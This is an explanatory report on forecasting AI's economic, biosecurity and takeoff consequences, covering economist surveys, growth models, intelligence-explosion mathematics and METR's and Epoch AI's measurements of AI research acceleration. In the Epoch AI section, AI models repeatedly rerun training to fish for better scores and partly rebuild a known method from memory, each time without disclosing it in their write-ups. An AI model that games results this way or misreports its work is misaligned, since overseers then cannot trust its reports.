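Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a good assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The descriptions don't specify how many businesses would use such AI.

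On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. They answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, so they might give rapid progress a higher chance today. All the groups then forecast the economy without assuming any particular rate of progress, and again assuming each of the three. The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth, averaged over five years, with 80% intervals for the last column.

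| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

For 2025–29, the economists' 80% interval for annual growth ran from 1.0% to 4.0% unconditionally and from 1.2% to 5.5% with rapid AI progress. No group's median was close to the roughly 30% a year that some researchers have discussed AI causing. Growing at 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% would still make the economy about 25% larger by 2050.

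Most economists therefore expected much better AI without much faster growth. They most often cited slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

The economists expected larger changes in labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist forecast 61.0% for 2030, or about 59% with rapid progress. Pooling all the economists' answers for 2030 gives an 80% interval of 57–65% unconditionally and 53–64% with rapid progress. For 2050, the median forecast was 58.3%, or 55.0% with rapid progress, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives an 80% interval of 45.5–61% with rapid progress. The pooled forecasts for that year gave a roughly one-in-seven chance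 that participation would be below 45%.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would mean around 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 than slow progress. Economists expected labor force participation of 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. Among about 270 million adults, that difference of 4.2 percentage points is 11 million people, which the researchers round down. They warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ in other ways too.

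### Splitting up the uncertainty

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Tom Cunningham (2025) compared many published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and explained why they differ so much: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, sceptics and enthusiasts would mostly agree about the economy if they agreed on how capable AI will become. That would support the view that AI's consequences are easier to forecast than its arrival date.

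Karger and colleagues tested this idea by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts. For growth in 2025–29, they first fitted two bell curves to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, one for the unconditional forecasts and one for the forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress.

They had not asked for 10th and 90th percentiles under slow or moderate progress, so they combined the two and worked out what each economist must have believed. An unconditional forecast is an average over the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. If an economist expects 2.5% growth overall, 3.3% with rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance, then growth without rapid progress, *g*, must satisfy

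2.5 = 0.14 × 3.3 + 0.86 × *g*

which makes *g* about 2.4%. A similar calculation gives the variance. For 11–21% of economists, depending on the question, the calculation gave an impossible negative variance, and the researchers left those answers out.

They then pooled the curves, which is like choosing a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve. The pooled growth rates have a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points and so a variance of about 2.23. Applying the law of total variance repeatedly divides that variance as follows.

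| Source of variance in forecasts of growth for 2025–29 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about growth within a scenario was therefore more than 50 times as large as disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities. The pattern was the same for AI experts (14.3% against 0.5%) and superforecasters (10.8% against 0.5%). Most of the variance came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts rather than from disagreement among them.

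The economists became less certain when they assumed rapid progress. The standard deviation of their pooled forecasts rose by a third, from 1.49 points to 1.98. It fell only slightly, to 1.36, when they assumed slow or moderate progress. One economist explained that rapid progress could bring much faster innovation, but also costly disruption that would hide some of the gains.

### Why the 0.3% is so small

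The last figure in the table looks like strong evidence against Cunningham, but it depends on how much economists think AI progress matters. In this method, the variance that comes from disagreement about AI progress is

(difference in average growth between the scenarios)² × (variance of the probabilities given to rapid progress)

The economists expected growth to be about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. If their probabilities for rapid progress had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, their disagreement about AI progress contributed a variance of 1² × 0.08² ≈ 0.006, which is 0.3% of 2.23. They could have disagreed much more about AI progress without changing this share much, since most of them expected even rapid progress to change growth only modestly.

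Karger and colleagues give a hypothetical example with the opposite result. Forecaster A thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance and would bring 8% growth. Forecaster B thinks it has a 10% chance and would bring 6% growth. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of 2.0–2.4%. In this example, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for only 3%. If both sides expect advanced AI to transform the economy, their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether it will arrive.

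Cunningham and Karger could therefore both be right about different people. Cunningham compared published forecasts. At one end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and at the other, some models have growth exploding. Acemoglu and the explosive-growth theorists agree about much of the economics but have very different AI in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme views of AI progress. Their conclusion is fairly well supported for the economists they did survey, because those who gave rapid progress an above-average chance forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest. Respondents in a related panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely but made much the same economic forecasts.

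### What counts as disagreement about AI's effects

Some of the 16.1% has nothing to do with AI, because economists who expect the same AI progress can still disagree about immigration, trade or the next recession. With slow progress, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts ran from 1.5% to 2.2%, so they disagreed even when AI changed little. With rapid progress, it ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. That range is more than twice as wide, and the extra disagreement is probably about AI. Subtracting each economist's slow-progress forecast from their rapid-progress forecast would give a cleaner measure of disagreement about AI, because views about the rest of the economy would largely cancel out.

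Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave slow progress chances ranging from 17% to 60%, and the method counts the resulting differences in growth as disagreement within a scenario. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. If the economists' odds between the two had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, that would add about (0.6 × 0.3)² ≈ 0.03 to the variance, or between 1% and 2% of the total. Disagreement about progress would then account for several times the reported 0.3% of the variance, but still far less than 16.1%.

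Respondents may not all have pictured the same AI. Each scenario covers research, programming, creative work and robots, and progress could be rapid in some of these and slow in others. One economist might also assume progress that barely counts as rapid, while another assumes far more capable AI. Their disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues read the respondents' written explanations and found that those who departed from the descriptions mostly made the same change, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They therefore think the problem is small, though they accept that it would weaken their case against Cunningham.

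The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Of two people who assume slow progress until then, one may expect AGI in 2035 and the other in 2070. They would disagree about the economy in 2050 largely because of timing, but the method would count this as disagreement about effects. In economists' forecasts of labour force participation, disagreement within scenarios made up 11.6% of the variance for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. Among AI experts, it rose from 15.5% to 61.7%. Some of that increase could be disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The figures for 2030 are better evidence, but they too come from a question about AI's pace rather than about when a particular capability would arrive.

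Disagreement is also different from error. For any group of forecasts and any outcome,

average squared error = (error of the average forecast)² + variance between forecasters

Suppose two economists forecast growth of 2% and 4%, and actual growth is 6%. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. That 10 is the sum of the squared error of their average forecast of 3%, which is 9, and the variance between the two forecasts, which is 1. If both had forecast 3%, they would have agreed completely and still missed by three points. The survey measures the variance between forecasters, but the error of their average forecast can't be known until there are results. Forecasters largely agreed that AI would not soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and they were wrong.

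The survey is therefore good evidence that economists would still disagree about growth even if they knew how fast AI would improve. It doesn't show that the speed of AI progress is easier to forecast than its effects. The unconditional forecasts for 2030 will be the first that anyone can score, and nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assume rapid progress unless it happens.

### A model with 15% growth

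*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), reaches far more dramatic numbers. It models the American economy up to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions. Each scenario is a forecast conditional on very detailed assumptions. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and does not present them as predictions.

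| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work, compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
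| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model has many equations, but a short formula gives nearly the same productivity gains:

gain in productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × how often people use AI × gain per task

Labour's share of income starts at 60%, and the gain per task is the natural logarithm of the productivity multiple, which is 0.8 for work that becomes 2.2 times as productive. In the extreme scenario the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14.4%, close to the full model's 13.4%. In the modest scenario it gives 0.7%. The extreme result is about 20 times the modest one, although no single assumption is more than three times its modest value. Most of the remaining increase in GDP comes from investment, which makes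 the stock of machines, buildings and computers 56% larger than it would be without AI.

Part of the difference from the economists' forecasts comes from how growth is measured. The 15.4% is growth in the twelve months before January 2030, while Karger and colleagues asked for a five-year average. Averaged over the five years from the start of 2025, growth is about 8% a year in the extreme scenario and 3.7% in the substantial one. The economists' median forecast of 3.3% if AI progress is rapid is therefore slightly below the substantial scenario and less than half the extreme one.

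The rest of the gap comes from assumptions about how businesses use AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that businesses use it widely and mostly let it work alone, while the economists expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030, even with rapid progress. Korinek and colleagues get more growth despite assuming less capable AI. They leave out advances in robotics, and even their extreme scenario has AI affecting only half of all tasks by 2030, whereas the economists were told to imagine AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. If people in the extreme scenario used AI as rarely as in the modest one, the formula would give a productivity gain of about 5% instead of 14%.

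Korinek and colleagues also assume that investment can expand quickly, because investors worldwide can pay for data centres, which take only a year or two to build. If investment responded a third as strongly, GDP would be 21% rather than 32% above its path without AI. Their model leaves out recessions, financial crises and political upheaval, any of which could reduce growth. It also leaves out ways in which AI could speed up its own improvement, so its growth estimate could instead be too low.

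This comparison supports Karger's view more than Cunningham's, at least if we count the speed of adoption as economics, as Cunningham does. People can assume similar or even more capable AI and still make growth forecasts that differ by several percentage points.

Some effects in the model are also much easier to forecast than others. Nobody knows how quickly wages for office and professional work would fall if AI took over much of it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the gap between actual wages and the level at which everyone could find work halves each year, and then try other speeds. With the AI of the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 29–37% higher than without AI across these speeds, but overall unemployment ranges from 3.1% if wages adjust at once to 15.2% if they adjust very slowly. With instant adjustment, workers in these occupations keep their jobs but earn 42% less than they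 would have without AI. A forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do and how much businesses would use it could therefore predict a large increase in output, but not whether the main harm would be lost jobs or lower pay.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. When they ran each person's answers through the model, the median growth rate for the final year was 5.3%. Members of the public in Karger's survey, who forecast growth directly, gave a median of 2.4%. Some of the gap comes from comparing a final year with a five-year average, and people may have changed their minds about AI between the surveys. The gap may also mean that many people have not worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or that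 they expect problems that the model leaves out.

### The virology test

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, and 1.5% assuming that AI could match a top team of experts on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

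The institute also asked when AI would reach that level, and most participants said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than most of them had forecast.

The forecasters may have misjudged the AI of their own time as much as its future progress. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, explains that the researchers did not measure how well teams of virologists did on the test until they had seen the forecasts, so nobody making a forecast knew exactly what score AI had to beat. This makes the mistake more understandable, but also more worrying, because a government relying on these dates would have thought the capability was distant when it was about to arrive or already had.

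The mistaken date may also have affected the 0.3%. If the risk is 1.5% when AI has the capability, an overall risk of 0.3% implies at most a 20% chance that AI has it (0.3/1.5). This calculation applies to one person's beliefs and only roughly to medians. Still, anyone who gave both figures and then learned that AI had passed the test should have either raised the 0.3% or decided that passing the test mattered less than they had thought.

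Nobody can yet say whether the 1.5% was right, because the forecast is for 2028. Even then, a single year could provide very little evidence about such a rare event. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic would multiply the odds in favour of the higher figure by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.99. Ten such years would multiply them by about 0.89, which would hardly change anyone's mind. An epidemic would multiply them by five, but investigators would first have to establish that people had caused it, and they still might not know whether AI had helped.

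Experts thought another hypothetical AI capability would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic to 1.25%, and expected two safeguards to bring it back down to 0.4%. AI companies would have to stop users from getting around their models' restrictions, and the law would have to require suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. If governments and companies took these steps and no epidemic followed, it would still be unclear whether the original warning had been correct or exaggerated.

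Researchers have, however, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, which is one step between a capable AI and a higher risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many participants would complete all the main tasks.

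| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but in the trial it made no statistically significant difference. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The trial was small, with about five successes in one group and four in the other, so a modest benefit is still possible.

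The forecasters had made the opposite mistake about the virology test, where AI did well much sooner than they expected. Doing well on a test of knowledge turned out to be a poor guide to how much AI would help beginners with practical work. The episode shows that researchers can sometimes check part of a conditional forecast long before they can check the final outcome. It does not show that effects are easier to predict than dates, because the forecasters were wrong about both the date and one of the effects.

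The same 77 people estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median was 0.3%. When they answered, AI had already passed the virology test. The earlier experts had thought the risk would be 1.5% if that happened. The questions and panels were mostly different, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they are a reason to doubt that a conditional forecast reliably predicts what people will believe once its condition is met.

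Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the results if researchers repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast was that 7% of the group using AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a new trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters would put the yearly risk at 0.7%.

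## What follows once AI can do AI research

Most conditional forecasts about advanced AI depend on a forecast of what happens to AI progress once AI can do AI research. People may have decades to adapt to each new ability if the pace barely changes, but they may have only months if it speeds up enough. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability.

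In 1965, I. J. Good forecast that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, would be built by the end of the twentieth century. He also forecast what would follow if one were built. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

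The missed date doesn't refute the conditional part of Good's prediction, which nobody could test while people did all the AI research. AI now does some of it, so forecasters can at least check whether this speeds up progress. But IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* notes that Good's idea was more about how the explosion would begin than about its later course. Anyone planning for one also needs to know how fast and how far it would go.

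### Faster research, harder problems

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building more of them. Most takeoff forecasts are about software, because better software doesn't have to wait for new factories.

Better software lets a company get more research out of the same chips, and more research produces better software. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

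A single number, *r*, can show which effect wins. It is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software quality doubles the amount of research done each month. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but the work goes twice as fast, so

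time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
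| 1.25 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |

In the top row, every generation of AI designs a better one, as Good predicted, but there is no explosion. His conclusion therefore needs more than a machine that can improve on itself. In the bottom row, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 46 months. No real technology could do that, so progress would hit some limit first.

For years, a company just above the threshold would not notice much difference from being just below it. Ten doublings take 71 months if *r* is 0.95 and 52 months if it is 1.05.

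In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues produced the most detailed measurements of *r*. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its value for software, about 1.25, from their work on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. It also treats one of the numbers behind this value as uncertain by around a factor of ten, which is easily enough to put *r* above or below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the same measurements and concludes that returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

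### Ovens and bakers

Erdil is also one of the best-known sceptics of a fast takeoff. The sceptics' best argument is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and smarter software does not supply more chips. On this view, adding more AI researchers without more chips would soon stop increasing research output.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the condition for a software explosion depends on how easily extra thinking can make up for missing chips. If it can do so easily, the condition is the same as in the simple model. If it can't, each discovery must make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. That seems unlikely, since companies have needed ever more researchers and chips to keep up their pace of progress.

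In an intermediate case, thinking and computing power would matter equally, so doubling the thinking would multiply research output by only √2, or about 1.4. Progress would then speed up only if *r* were above 2. If *r* were 1.25 for the two inputs together, each doubling would take 23% longer than the last.

The measurements may also be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the measurements come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance greatly in large training runs but much less in small ones, so researchers without growing computing power might never have found it worth using.

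The same paper suggests that AI researchers could get around a shortage of chips by learning more from small experiments, running each experiment more efficiently, switching to methods that need less computing, or finding improvements that need no experiments at all. Better AI might also have better judgement about what to try, which the simple model leaves out because it only counts the amount of research. Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips during a takeoff, so assuming a fixed stock makes the forecast more conservative.

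People can be a bottleneck too. If a tenth of the work still needs a person working at normal speed, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole only tenfold. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, better AI helps research by making each chip do more and by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. In the long run, the weaker of these two effects sets the limit, so if AI becomes more efficient but never learns to do the last few tasks, the people doing those tasks would limit the pace of research.

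Training takes time as well. In the bottom row of the table, the tenth doubling takes less than two months. If training a new model takes three months, improvements will arrive faster than the company can build them into its models. Some improvements, such as more efficient ways to run an existing model, don't require retraining, but many do. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August 2026, and its simulated takeoffs became somewhat slower.

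### How much progress in how little time

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that if AI fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here means the combined yearly gains from better software and more computing power at their recent pace. More chips would add to the progress from software.

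*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* illustrates a very large gain by quoting Ryan Greenblatt on a millionfold improvement in software, or about 20 doublings. A company might start with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and end with 30 million much more capable AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt puts the gap between the improved AIs and the top human expert at about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. The paper calls these estimates a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its authors don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

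The AI Futures Project's model forecasts how long it would take to get from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Besides coding, it tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate. Brendan Halstead thought the model's longest takeoffs were too long because it leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Halstead therefore capped each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. These caps alone guarantee at least a 25% chance that takeoff lasts no more than two years, 50% for five years and 75% for ten. To allow for slow steps that must happen in sequence, Halstead also gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum.

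None of these figures is an estimate of when takeoff will start. In their surveys, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of high-level machine intelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that answers to questions about an intelligence explosion stayed fairly stable from survey to survey, while the forecast dates in the same surveys moved by more than a decade. We would expect this if people base their view of the consequence on a mechanism and their dates on the news. They may also just have thought less about the consequence, and stable answers can still be wrong.

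### Inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. In the second half of 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing staff about 15 times and examining data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures, which compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

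| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3–3 |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the unreleased models rule out an explanation one could defend from the public models alone, that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace.

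METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lifland and colleagues infer from the 80% estimate that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. One way to get that number is to attribute 80% of a doubling in pace to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better software and more computing power. If each used to provide half the progress and computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the software speed-up. Better software, in turn, depends on both researchers'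 work and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times.

Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up in work must now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

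These figures suggest that AI is greatly speeding up research, but that the returns are low, since a roughly tenfold increase in work has only doubled the pace. If Cotra is right, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the current pace. One or two years of faster progress could be the start of an explosion or the result of a large one-off improvement in researchers' tools. To tell which, we need to know whether the pace keeps rising and how much of any rise comes from extra chips.

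METR may have seen non-public evidence on whether *r* is above 1. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge the question. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that finding largely on trust.

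There are a few other reasons for caution. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the tests are becoming too easy to show differences between the best models. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

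Anthropic meets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the company has already crossed it. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. A threshold that a forecast can satisfy is useful as an early warning but much less useful for scoring a prediction, because people can agree that the company has met it and still disagree about whether the acceleration has happened yet.

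### A method the models did not find

METR's estimate is for a company where people still direct the research, but Good's condition and most forecasts of takeoff require AI that can do the research without them. Epoch AI tested a small part of that ability in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the researchers' paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

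OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous count, apparently by copying older methods. But its version made training much slower, and after the same running time it had only 15% of the improvement. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve on the starting point. Both AIs repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither made this clear in its write-up. Fable 5 had described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would therefore have to check all the results, which removes some of the benefit of having AI do the research.

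Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, and they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. So the models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

This is only one task, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. Epoch AI chose a human project that had worked well enough to publish, but many human researchers spend 3,000 hours of processor time on ideas that fail. A fairer test would give people the same budget and count their failures too. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

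A second test had a similar result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests use tasks with easily checked answers, which real research often lacks. In its test, AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

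These results are compatible with METR's, because AI can double a company's pace by doing most of the programming and running experiments while people decide what is worth trying. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". METR's work supports the first step of the argument, that AI can speed up AI research. Epoch AI's test is evidence that the trigger for a full takeoff has not yet occurred. Neither measures how much harder each improvement becomes once AI does all the work, which determines whether there is an explosion.

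### The date of the next milestone

A takeoff forecast is about what will follow one milestone, but it also helps date the next. Anyone who forecasts when AI will beat top experts at everything is adding a lag to the date when AI can replace human researchers, and that lag is a conditional forecast even if they never state it.

In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their forecast implies a view about how soon it would follow AI that can replace human researchers. It can't arrive first, because it could also replace them. If the forecasters were certain that AI would be able to replace researchers by the end of 2027, they would have to give a 35–65% chance that the stronger AI would also arrive by then. If they were only 75% sure, the chance of the stronger AI arriving by then, given that AI could replace researchers, would have to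 be 47–87%. Both cases imply a good chance of a takeoff that takes about a year at most. A reader who agrees with them about when AI will replace researchers, but expects the next step to take three years, should reject their date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

Their first date depends much less on feedback. One of their methods extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and still predicts that AI will replace human researchers by the end of 2027. Another, a simple model by Tom Davidson, derives the date from what is expected to come afterwards. It assumes that a software explosion will happen and finds that superintelligence is about a year away, which implies that AI must replace researchers during 2027.

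The second date may be more or less certain than the first, depending on how the start of takeoff is related to its length. Suppose AI replaces researchers in either 2028 or 2034, and the rest of takeoff lasts either one year or five. If AI research is easy, takeoff might start early and go quickly, whereas if it is hard, takeoff might start late and go slowly, so the second milestone would come in 2029 or 2039. But a later start would also leave more time to build chips, which could make takeoff faster. If the late start goes with the short takeoff, and the early start with the long one, the second milestone would come in 2033 or 2035, and a forecaster would know its date more precisely than the date of the first.

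## When the date changes the consequences, and how to plan without one

A conditional forecast leaves out the question of when its trigger will occur. That works well only if the consequence is about equally likely whenever the trigger comes. To allow for the date, a forecaster can split the future into periods and add up the chance of the consequence C in each, including the case where the trigger never occurs:

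P(C) = P(early) × P(C | early) + P(late) × P(C | late) + P(never) × P(C | never)

In this made-up example, the trigger is AGI and the consequence is a catastrophe.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Risk of catastrophe in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Late | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Never | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 16.2% |

Now the forecaster learns that new chip factories are behind schedule, and moves 20 percentage points of probability from early to late arrival. The contributions become 6%, 6% and 0.2%, and the total falls to 12.2%. The risk given that AGI arrives at all falls from 20% (16/80) to 15% (12/80), although the forecaster has learned nothing about how dangerous AGI would be in either period.

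The total risk changes by the probability moved times the difference between the two risks, or 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 4 percentage points. If the risk were 20% in both periods, moving probability between them would not change the total. So forecasters can check whether they need a date by asking whether they expect a late arrival to have different consequences from an early one.

The answer to "How likely is a catastrophe if AGI arrives?" is therefore an average over arrival dates. Two people who disagree only about timing can answer 20% and 15%, and so seem to disagree about the risk in each period. Their answers can also go out of date. Anyone who followed the AI Futures Project in moving their dates earlier in November 2026, and who thinks early arrival is more dangerous, should also have raised their overall estimate of the risk. Giving a separate forecast for each arrival period avoids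 both problems.

### What might be different by 2035

Toby Ord's Forethought essay compares transformative AI arriving in 2028 with it arriving in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and the main companies and technologies would be familiar. Ord would bet on something like the story in *AI 2027*, with a company recklessly letting AI improve itself.

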